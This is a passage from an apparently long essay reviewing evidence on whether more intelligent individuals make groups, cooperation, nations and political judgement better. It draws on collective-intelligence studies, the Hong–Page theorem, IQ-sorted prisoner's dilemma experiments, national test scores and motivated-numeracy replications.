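Blanchard and colleagues studied pairs working on tasks with a single correct answer. They tested each person's reasoning alone and then gave the pair a parallel version of the same test, along with tests of vocabulary and mathematical knowledge. They also measured confidence, since a pair has no majority and may follow its more confident member. The title of their paper summarises the result as "equal parts cognitive ability and confidence plus a pinch of social sensitivity". Individual ability mattered a good deal more than the 2010 study would suggest. But two people taking a reasoning test have little to organise and can check each other's answers, so this is close to the most favourable case for individual intelligence.

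Woolley and her collaborators now divide collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that the data supported these three factors within a hierarchy. A general factor can still sit at the top of that hierarchy, but the result makes it less likely that one score captures everything useful about a group.

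### How much the members' average IQ matters

Researchers were comparing members' IQs with group performance long before anyone proposed c. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, give an average correlation of 0.28 between the two. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues pooled five newer samples, totaling 366 groups, and found a correlation of only 0.06. The margin of error ran from −0.08 to 0.20. Because that range includes zero but not 0.28, the new estimate is consistent with no correlation and seems inconsistent with the earlier average.

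One of the five samples lowers the average considerably. In the other four, average IQ had a positive correlation with performance, between 0.07 and 0.20, and the mean weighted by sample size is about 0.15. The fifth was a field study of 59 teams that were not randomly assembled, and its correlations were −0.02 on one task and −0.21 on another. Leaving out the fifth sample doesn't settle the answer, but it shows how much one sample can change an average of five. Rowe and colleagues say that about 80% of the studies they reviewed were too small to detect the relationships under study.

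Another difference is that most of the newer samples measured performance on one short task, such as checkers or an hour of design. That is an unreliable measure of how good a group is, and unreliable measures push correlations towards zero. The older meta-analyses included teams in real organisations, whose performance often matters more and builds up over months. But a firm that can attract more able people can often afford better equipment and managers, which would make the older correlation too high. The true figure for an ordinary group task plausibly lies between 0.06 and 0.28.

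The claim about whole societies also depends on how much groups would improve if everyone's IQ rose. The average IQs of randomly chosen groups of three vary less than individual IQs, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The standard deviation of these averages is 15/√3, or about 8.7 points, so raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would raise each group's average by about 1.7 of these standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.28, performance would rise by 1.7 × 0.28, or about half a standard deviation, and a previously average group would do better than about 69% of today's groups. With a correlation of 0.15, it would do better than about 60%, and with 0.06, about 54%.

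This calculation assumes that IQ causes the difference in performance and that the relationship stays linear. Nobody has shown either for a 15-point gain in everyone at once. The calculation still suggests that the weak claim, that intelligence helps other things being equal, probably holds for small groups on tasks like these. Such a gain might well be welcome, but many groups would still perform worse than today's good groups.

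### The Hong–Page theorem

A group's average IQ also doesn't show whether its members are good at the same things. In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem on this question in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people search for solutions, which may or may not accompany differences in sex, race or background.

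In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from some solution, looks for better ones in a characteristic way, and stops on reaching one that he or she cannot improve. A solver's ability is the average value of these stopping points over all the possible starting points. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make any further improvement. The theorem makes these assumptions:

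- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and one solution is the best.
- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search stands short of the best solution, at least one kind of solver can move it on.
- One kind of solver has higher ability than all the others.

Suppose solvers are drawn at random and every kind has some chance of appearing. According to the theorem, with probability 1, there is a team size and a larger pool of candidates for which a randomly drawn team does better than an equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

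A small example shows why. There are four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the search is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can get from 40 or 60 to 100 but can't improve on 80. Cat can get from 40 to 100 but can't improve on 60 or 80. Ben can only get from 80 to 100.

| Who works on the problem | Start at 40 | Start at 60 | Start at 80 | Start at 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
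| Ann | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Cat | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ann and a second Ann | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Ann and Cat | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Ann and Ben | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ben is the least able of the three, but he is Ann's only useful partner because he can do the one thing she can't. The theorem's proof extends this idea to a pool big enough to fill a whole team with solvers like Ann. The team of the best individuals then consists entirely of Anns and gets stuck wherever she does. A big enough random team will include every kind of solver, so someone can always move the search on.

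The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that, put this way, the theorem is close to trivial. It compares a team of identical copies with a team that contains every kind of solver, including the best. The copies obviously add nothing to one another, and no real employer chooses between these two teams. She also found a mistake in the statement of the theorem. If two solutions have the same value, two solvers might move the search back and forth between them forever, so the theorem needs the assumption that no two values are equal.

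Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which the teams of the best solvers were not copies of a single solver. They arranged 2,000 solutions with random values in a circle. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11 places, and checked whether a step of any of these lengths led to a better solution. Random teams of ten beat a team of the ten best solvers by about two points on a scale of 100. Hong and Page thought this was because the best solvers had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places. Thompson thought the random teams won because of their randomness, and noted that random choices often improve a search procedure for reasons unrelated to diversity.

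The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to that last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that choosing a team at random helps in this model because it tends to produce members with different step lengths, and these differences lead to better solutions. Singer seems to be right about the simulations, since a random draw that happened to produce ten identical solvers would have no advantage. The theorem is still trivial, but a trivial result can correct a common mistake, such as hiring the ten highest scorers on one test without asking whether they all have the same weaknesses.

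The simulated result also depends on the kind of problem. When values are random, the value of one solution gives no information about the solutions next to it, so there is little for an expert to learn. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the randomness of the values and found that teams of the best individuals could beat diverse teams on smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values. Many practical problems are at least partly smooth, such as bridge building, where an engineer who has built one good bridge knows a lot about how to build another.

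The theorem is therefore poor evidence that diversity generally matters more than ability. It does show that how much another able person adds depends on who is already in the group, and that a less able person may add more. It also doesn't apply to a mind so able that it never gets stuck, because the assumptions rule one out. If Ann learned how to improve on 80, she would score 100 without Ben's help.

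The model also has no process loss, since its solvers hand over their work instantly and never misunderstand one another. In Woolley's overview, real groups with a moderate mixture of cognitive styles, such as thinking in words or in diagrams, had the highest collective intelligence, while groups with a very wide mixture had trouble settling on a strategy. The solvers in the theorem also all want the same solution, so none of them gains by stopping the search at 80.

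## Intelligence and cooperation, from laboratory games to nations

People in real groups can often gain at the group's expense. A fisherman earns more by exceeding his quota whatever the others do, but if all of them exceed it, the fish run out. This is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Because the selfish choice isn't a mistake in reasoning, better reasoning may not help and might do harm.

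### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have used to study people, animals and, more recently, AI models. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what the first player gets, and the same figures apply to the second player.

| First player's choice | If the second player cooperates | If the second player defects |
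|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who reason correctly get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. More intelligence would only help them see sooner that they should defect.

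In practice, about half of people cooperate in a single round. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the finding in its title. The researchers had expected this because more intelligent people should more easily grasp the unfamiliar features of the experiment that make defection the better choice.

A related game gave the opposite result. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) describes a trust experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player could pass money to another, who could then send some back. A purely selfish receiver would send nothing back, so a purely selfish sender should pass nothing. Yet players with higher IQs passed more, and as receivers they returned more to generous senders and less to stingy ones. The evidence on single encounters is too mixed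 to show that intelligence reliably makes people more or less cooperative.

### How repetition makes cooperation possible

Cooperation is more likely when the same two players keep meeting and neither knows which round will be the last. Suppose both play "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, which reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

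A player who goes on cooperating gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, because the other player retaliates:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating pays at least as well if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the extra payoff a player gets by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from that defection and the payoff under permanent retaliation. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection.

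A high enough δ makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee that it will start. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone. If everyone knows which round is the last, players can defect in that round without fear of retaliation. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

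Intelligence could help players cooperate in several ways. A player with more foresight may give the next round more weight, which could raise δ from 0.4 to 0.6 and make cooperation worthwhile. An abler player may also think of a strategy that depends on what the other player did, which is harder to come up with than "always defect", and may make fewer errors in carrying it out, since doing so takes memory and attention. These abilities would not make cooperation worthwhile for two strangers who will almost certainly never meet again.

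### Experiments that sort players by test score

The economist Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their institution's average SAT score. But Jones had only institutional averages, not the players' own scores, and selective colleges also differ from others in wealth and much else. In a later experiment, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel measured the players' own IQs. Pairs with a higher average IQ were more likely to cooperate jointly, and players with high IQs were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

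In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Proto and his colleagues formed the groups themselves. Students at the University of Warwick first took Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers came to separate sessions and played many repeated games over about 45 minutes, with a new, anonymous partner for each game. The researchers did not explain the grouping to the students. Of about 100 participants they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

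In the main game, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group, while it stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

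The higher scorers did not seem to be kinder, since both groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The groups differed most clearly after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Lower scorers were more likely to defect next, which gained them 2 units at once but usually lost them far more later. Both groups nearly always retaliated after a partner defected, and the higher scorers, if anything, did so slightly more often.

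The researchers compare these lapses to goal neglect, in which people know a rule and can even state it but fail to apply it. If that is right, the gap should appear only where breaking an agreement brings an immediate gain. They tested this with other games:

| Game | Best lasting arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate and get 48 | Gain of 2 | Large |
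| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both compromise and get 48 | Gain of 4 | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | Both choose the joint venture and get 48 | Loss of 23 | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns getting 48 and 25 | Loss of the whole payoff | Similar earnings, though higher scorers took turns more |

In a stag hunt, the only reason to abandon the joint venture is fear that the other player will. Both groups soon cooperated and continued to do so. So intelligence helped when players had to resist a temptation, but made little difference to earnings when they only had to coordinate.

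The advantage also mostly disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma itself when the chance of another round, δ, fell to 0.5. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session of higher scorers. The simple condition does not explain this, because with these payoffs cooperation can last if δ is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, which is well below 0.5.

The players' expectations about one another probably explain the failure. Suppose each player either always defects or starts by cooperating and retaliates if the other player defects. When the game has a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the cooperative strategy does better than always defecting if at least 16% of the other players use it. When the chance is 50%, at least 38% must use it. Cooperation was therefore possible but riskier in the shorter games, and the prospect of everyone gaining from it was not enough to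 make more intelligent players take the risk.

Some of the gap in the longer games came from practice, because higher scorers decided faster and so played more rounds. But after equal numbers of rounds, an estimated 21% of the higher scorers and 43% of the lower scorers were still using "always defect".

A player's earnings also depended on the rest of the group. At that same point, the best available strategy was the same kind of conditional cooperation in both groups, but a player using it could expect 42.4 units a round among the higher scorers, 15% more than the 36.8 among the lower scorers.

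Nobody can assign intelligence at random, and people who score high on Raven's matrices may differ in other ways that matter. The researchers found that the groups were otherwise reasonably similar, and they also sorted players by personality for comparison. Agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end. Conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

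### What happens when abilities are mixed

People seldom deal only with others of their own ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the four-round game with 214 people in Heidelberg. Half played in groups sorted by Raven score, and half in mixed groups. IQs ranged from 76 to 106 among the lower scorers and from 102 to 127 among the higher scorers.

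In the first 20 games, the sorted higher scorers cooperated about 10% more than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 units more per round. The sorted lower scorers cooperated about 22% less and earned 5.6 units less. Mixing therefore helped the lower scorers more than it hurt the higher scorers, and it raised average cooperation. After the twentieth game, the mixed groups had caught up with the sorted higher scorers. The sorted lower scorers also learned to cooperate more but never caught up. Lower scorers at Warwick had hardly improved, so the size of the gap depends on the setting and on how long people play.

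In mixed groups, higher scorers became less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected. The researchers explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their strategy or choose an action they did not intend. In their data, the average error rate was between 2% and 10%. At 2%, a pair has an 85% chance of getting through four rounds, or eight choices, without an error. At 10%, the chance is 43%. Small differences in error rates can have a large effect on cooperation, because a forgiving strategy earns less when partners make more errors, and players then shift towards grim trigger or constant defection.

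Knowing who is clever can also damage trust. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that giving players information about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less, and in one version of the battle of the sexes they tried to force their preferred outcome. Able people may therefore use their ability against a group's interests if they have a low opinion of the other members.

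### Sharing a resource that can run out

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can know exactly what their choices will do, because the game is simple. But people who share a forest or a fishery also have to work out how fast it grows back. Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, simulated this with tokens on a computer screen. Over six three-minute rounds, groups of four collected tokens worth two cents each. New tokens appeared at a rate that depended on how many remained, so a group that took too many too soon could run out.

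Members could message one another before each round. Nobody told them how fast the tokens grew back, how many rounds there would be, or that the growth rate would change after the third round, when it halved for some groups and doubled for others. A well-managed group could collect 55 tokens per person in a round (worth $1.10) at the higher rate and about 36 at the lower rate.

The researchers used the group's average college entrance score as a measure of general intelligence. They also tested each person's social intelligence by having them read a short story and work out what the characters were thinking and intending. They used the group's lowest score on this test, on the theory that one member who misreads everyone else can ruin an agreement.

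When growth halved, groups high in both general and social intelligence were the least likely to run out of tokens, and they collected more of what was available. Groups high in only one kind depleted the tokens sooner. Those with high general intelligence but low social intelligence did worst. They seem to have understood how to harvest quickly but not how to agree on restraint. When growth doubled, general intelligence helped groups take advantage of the change, and social intelligence mattered less because they didn't need to negotiate cuts.

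This is good evidence that general intelligence can make a shared problem worse, at least in the laboratory, but the sample was small. The University of Central Florida's press release, *Study finds high IQs won't be enough to prevent ecological disasters* (2019), says that 216 undergraduates took part. That makes 54 groups, or about 27 in each condition if they were evenly divided, which is few for estimating how two abilities interact. The paper is also inconsistent about one of its three measures, the change in harvesting after the growth rate shifts. The results treat a positive number as a larger harvest after the shift, but under the formula in the methods, a positive number would mean a smaller one. This does not affect the findings on depletion and on the share of tokens collected.

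A group can also cooperate and still manage a resource badly. In *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, Schill, Wijermans and colleagues (2016) used a computer model to reproduce experiments in which cooperative groups harvested too much or too little. They concluded that such groups also need ecological knowledge. The groups had managed one of the three tasks of collective problem-solving, reaching agreement, but not another, finding the right level of harvest. General intelligence should help groups find that level.

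Other influences may be as important as either kind of ability. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, gives a central role to social identification, meaning how strongly people see themselves as members of the group. Most of the studies it covers took place in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, communities that sustain a shared resource for a long time usually have rules about who may use it, monitor how much people take and punish those who take too much.

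Such rules can make cooperation the better choice in a single round, which intelligence cannot do. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an outsider fines anyone who defects 3 units. Defecting then brings 2 against a cooperator, where cooperating would bring 3, and −2 against a defector, where cooperating would bring 0. Players therefore do better by cooperating, whatever their IQs. But somebody has to set up the fine and collect it, and people may prefer to leave that work to others.

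### The argument for whole nations

Jones extended the case from laboratory groups to countries in his book *Hive Mind*. He claims that people with higher IQs are more patient and better at recognizing what kind of game they are in, so they sustain cooperation better. His larger conclusion is the book's subtitle, "How Your Nation's IQ Matters So Much More Than Your Own".

Test scores predict income much more strongly across countries than among people within one country. Jones explains this mainly by benefits that spill over to other people. Patient people save more, and their savings pay for machines that raise their neighbours' wages. People who can cooperate waste less on guarding against one another. Able voters may choose better policies, and skilled workers are more productive when their colleagues make few mistakes. Politics also resembles a repeated game, since a party that abuses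 its power may later be in opposition.

The laboratory results give this argument some support. At Warwick, a player who already used the best strategy gained a spillover of 15% from being among higher scorers. But each game had two players with equal power and identical payoffs. In a country, most people never deal with one another, and some groups have far more power than others to shape the rules. Landowners who profit from a bad law, for example, may be very patient in defending it.

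The link could also be stronger across countries for reasons unrelated to spillovers. Good government, for example, might raise both test scores and incomes. People within one country live under roughly the same government, so this would strengthen the link between scores and incomes only in comparisons across countries.

In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2009) used international tests of mathematics and science instead of IQ data. They put the results of different tests on a common scale and compared them with economic growth between 1960 and 2000. A country whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. After 40 years, a country growing at 4% would be a bit more than twice as rich as one that started level with it and grew at 2%.

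In *Education knowledge capital and economic growth*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2020) report that a model using test scores accounted for 73% of the variation in economic growth, compared with 25% for a similar model using years of schooling. They explain that counting years treats a year of school in Peru or Ghana as equal to one in Finland or Korea. Test scores also capture what children learn from their families and friends.

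These results concern skills that schools can teach, and the authors interpret them that way. Scores on international school tests are related to general intelligence, but they also reflect how well students have learned material such as fractions. The outcome is also economic growth, which a country can have without fairer courts or cleaner rivers.

### Why the national figures are hard to interpret

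The best-known collection of national IQs has serious faults. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published figures for 185 countries in 2002, but they had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative, and a test familiar to children in one country may be strange to children in another. Random errors would hide a real relationship, but systematic ones could create a false one, for instance if the worst samples came from the poorest countries. The international school tests are much better, though they cover fewer poor countries and miss children not in school.

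Reverse causation remains a problem even with better measurement, because wealth may raise a country's test scores. Many of the tests that Hanushek and Woessmann used were also given late in the period whose growth the scores were meant to explain.

Hanushek, in *The economic value of improved schools*, maintains that researchers can now answer such concerns satisfactorily if they measure skills correctly. He and Woessmann had tried three approaches in their 2009 paper:

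- They used only the differences in test scores that they could trace to features of school systems, such as external exams. Growth is unlikely to have caused those differences. The method fails, however, if countries with well-designed schools also have well-designed courts and tax offices.
- They compared immigrants in the United States who came from the same country but had gone to school in different places. Scores in the home country predicted earnings for those who had gone to school there. This is fairly strong evidence that skills raise a person's own pay, but it does not show that they improve a country's institutions.
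- They found that countries whose scores improved over time also tended to grow faster than before. This rules out any cause that never changes, such as geography. It does not rule out a reform that improved the schools and the economy together.

Better skills probably cause some growth, but the evidence on the size of the effect is much weaker. There is also little evidence here for judging Jones's claim that intelligence produces better government.

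Institutions can greatly change how prosperous people become, even when they began with similar abilities. North and South Korea were one country until 1945. The North is now among the poorest countries in Asia and the South among the richest, a gap that no plausible difference in inborn ability could have caused. If South Koreans now score higher on tests, the obvious reasons are better food and schooling, which resulted from how the South was governed.

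Some economists think the influence also runs the other way. In 2004 Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued that human capital (people's skills and education) is a more basic source of growth than political institutions. In their account, poor countries often grow first under sensible policies, sometimes set by a dictator, and improve their institutions later. This would support the weak claim that more able populations get better institutions, other things equal. But schooling also changes what people expect of a government and how easily they can organise, so it is hard to credit intelligence alone.

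In *Harnessing the benefits of diversity to address socio-environmental governance challenges*, Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2022) built one model of cognitive ability, diversity and problem complexity, and fitted it to small groups, American states and countries. They point out that including more kinds of people adds ways of seeing a problem but may also add conflicting aims. Although the same model can fit a group of four and a country, the causes may differ between them.

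### The rise in test scores over the twentieth century

Following the same countries over time avoids some of these difficulties. In many industrial countries, performance on IQ tests rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century. The philosopher James Flynn, for whom the Flynn effect is named, calculated in 1984 that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Because test makers rescale the tests, the gain appears only when people take old versions. Fifty years at this rate add up to 15 points, or a full standard deviation, which is the closest historical equivalent to an experiment in making everyone more intelligent.

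Over the same period, incomes rose, child deaths fell, and more countries became democracies. Carbon emissions and the number of countries with nuclear weapons also rose. Test scores would correlate with almost anything that rose steadily during the century, good or bad, so the correlations are nearly worthless as evidence.

Scores on Raven's matrices, the test that Proto and his colleagues used, rose faster than scores on most other intelligence tests. If the relationship they found held over time, people should now cooperate considerably more in laboratory games than they did in the 1950s. In 2022 Mingliang Yuan and colleagues pooled 511 American experiments on social dilemmas from 1956 to 2017 and found only a slight increase in cooperation. Jones would predict an increase, but Americans also became richer and moved to cities during those years, which could explain it instead.

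It is also unclear how far intelligence itself rose. People gained much more on puzzles made of shapes than on vocabulary or arithmetic, which would be surprising if a single general ability had increased. Flynn came to think that modern schooling and work had accustomed people to abstract categories and hypothetical questions. That change in thinking is real, but it may be narrower than a gain of 15 points suggests. Defenders of the strong claim can therefore argue that it remains untested, while anyone who accepts the gains as real has to explain why so many old social problems persisted despite them.

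In some countries the trend has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores among Norwegian conscripts had fallen for men born after the mid-1970s. Scores had also fallen between brothers, which points to a change in the environment. Norway's institutions have not obviously become worse, but the fall is modest, and these men have only recently begun to run them.

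## Intelligence in political judgement and leadership

In a democracy, better institutions depend partly on voters, who have to judge whether policies work, and on the leaders they elect. The weak claim predicts that more intelligent people will judge disputed policies more accurately and that more intelligent leaders will govern better. Psychologists have tested the prediction about voters in large experiments. The evidence about leaders is more limited because researchers can't assign leaders at random.

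### The motivated numeracy experiment

People often disagree about facts that researchers can study, such as whether a gun law reduces crime. Many of them may be unable to follow the evidence, or they may be able to follow it but prefer to agree with their own side. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment designed so that these two explanations predict opposite results.

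They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with figures. They also asked them to interpret a small table. For some participants, it gave the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| Group | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

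Participants did not see the last column. People who used the cream were less likely to get better, but many people conclude that it works because 223 is by far the largest number. That number is largest only because more people used the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the cream did work. The remaining participants saw the same numbers as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the headings were again swapped for some of them.

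Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better whichever answer was right, and 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. In the gun versions, only 57% of that tenth answered correctly, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Less numerate people (three correct answers on the numeracy test) were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the data supported their political side than when the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate people (seven correct answers), the gap was 45 points.

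Kahan and colleagues think numerate people do the hard calculation only when their first impression is unwelcome. A liberal who glances at the table and thinks the gun ban increased crime has a reason to check, and may have the skill to find the mistake. If the first glance suggests the ban worked, the same liberal has no reason to look further.

Kahan and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma. Everyone would be better off if policy followed the evidence, but one voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, and a voter whose opinion goes against their group may lose friends or even work. Very few factual questions become tests of loyalty like this, they add. For instance, Americans of different parties do not disagree about whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. On such questions, the researchers expect greater ability to bring people closer to the evidence.

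### Attempts to repeat the result

If the finding is right, a more able public would be more divided on the questions that already divide it. But other researchers have mostly failed to replicate it. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces an email in which Kahan complained that their study differed from his in the number of participants and in how much they varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is reasonable, because a study with few participants, or with participants who are nearly all numerate, could easily miss the effect.

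That objection does not apply to the best later test. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original authors that it would be representative enough. They kept the numbers from the original table but applied them to five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

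Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether it did or not. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half clearly favoured answers that suited their politics and the more numerate half barely did, though that difference could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by independent teams to reproduce Kahan's finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results.

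Motivated numeracy may still occur if numerate people defend their own prior beliefs rather than their party's. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found no motivated numeracy among 1,000 American adults when they grouped participants by politics, but they did find it when they grouped them by prior opinions about gun control, and even about the skin cream. However, this analysis was unplanned and the data were rather strange. In two of the four versions, more numerate people were less likely to be right, which neither of Kahan's explanations predicts. Stagnaro and colleagues also looked at prior beliefs and found no such pattern.

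In the original study, Kahan and colleagues estimated that the partisan gap was 20 points larger among highly numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. The later evidence makes it more likely that numeracy helps people read disputed data correctly, even when they dislike the answer.

This supports the weak claim, but it doesn't mean that abler people would agree more. Suppose that less numerate people are right 40% of the time when the correct answer is unwelcome and 49% of the time when it is welcome, and that more numerate people are right 51% and 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, but the 9-point gap is close to the one that Stagnaro and colleagues found.) Making everyone more numerate would then produce more correct answers on both sides, but the gap between the sides would still be 9 points.

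Presenting the figures better may narrow the gap more easily. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that showing the data as shaded lines instead of a table raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, although the improvement was no larger for guns than for skin cream.

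### Favouring one's own side

The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found a similarly weak link between ability and bias in quite different tasks. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) report that intelligence has very little relation to the size of "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions or group.

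In one of their experiments, participants read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% of them thought Germany should ban it. The figures were in fact the Ford Explorer's. The 27-point gap was as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

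Most of this research used university students, whose narrow range of intelligence may have weakened the correlations, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because some correlations were zero. The result also depends on the instructions. When researchers explicitly told participants to ignore their own beliefs, as in a logic test with absurd premises, more intelligent people did so more successfully. They seem to be better at setting an opinion aside once they know they should, as jurors do when a court instructs them, but no better at noticing the need for themselves, as newspaper readers usually must.

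*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) notes that people who do better on tests of reasoning about new problems also tend to do better on tests of rationality. Stanovich's finding about myside bias therefore seems to be an exception.

### Forecasting political events

Ability is more clearly useful in political forecasting, when a judge later scores the predictions. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a world-events forecasting tournament for university teams. Psychologists including Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the group that won two years in a row. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the group's participants about 199 events. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian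 state by the end of September 2011.

The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so exaggerating to please their own side makes their expected score worse.

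Some forecasters in the tournament were consistently more accurate than others, so luck alone does not explain their success. Cognitive ability was among the main predictors of accuracy, along with political knowledge and open-mindedness. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the better forecasters both knew more and were better at reasoning about new problems. All the participants had university degrees, so the results may understate how much ability matters in the wider population.

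Training and teamwork also improved accuracy, and the evidence for their effects is stronger than the evidence for the effect of intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned some people to training in probability and some to teams of about 15 who shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. Intelligence was not randomly assigned, so part of its apparent effect may come from education or interest in the news.

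Different incentives may explain why ability does little to reduce bias in Stanovich's experiments but helps in a forecasting tournament. Forecasters who favour their own side get worse scores, while ordinary partisans face no penalty for being wrong. Kahan's account of loyalty would predict this difference even if his result about numeracy was a fluke. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and many forecasting questions do not divide Americans by party. Forecasts also do not settle political choices. Two people can agree that a carbon tax has a 90% chance of reducing emissions and still disagree about who should pay it.

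### Do able leaders govern better?

Researchers seldom have intelligence test scores for presidents, so they have often studied education instead. Education is a poor substitute, because a degree may reflect family wealth as much as ability, and Abraham Lincoln had only about a year of formal schooling. Comparing countries led by educated people with countries led by uneducated people is also misleading, because well-run countries may be more likely to choose educated leaders.

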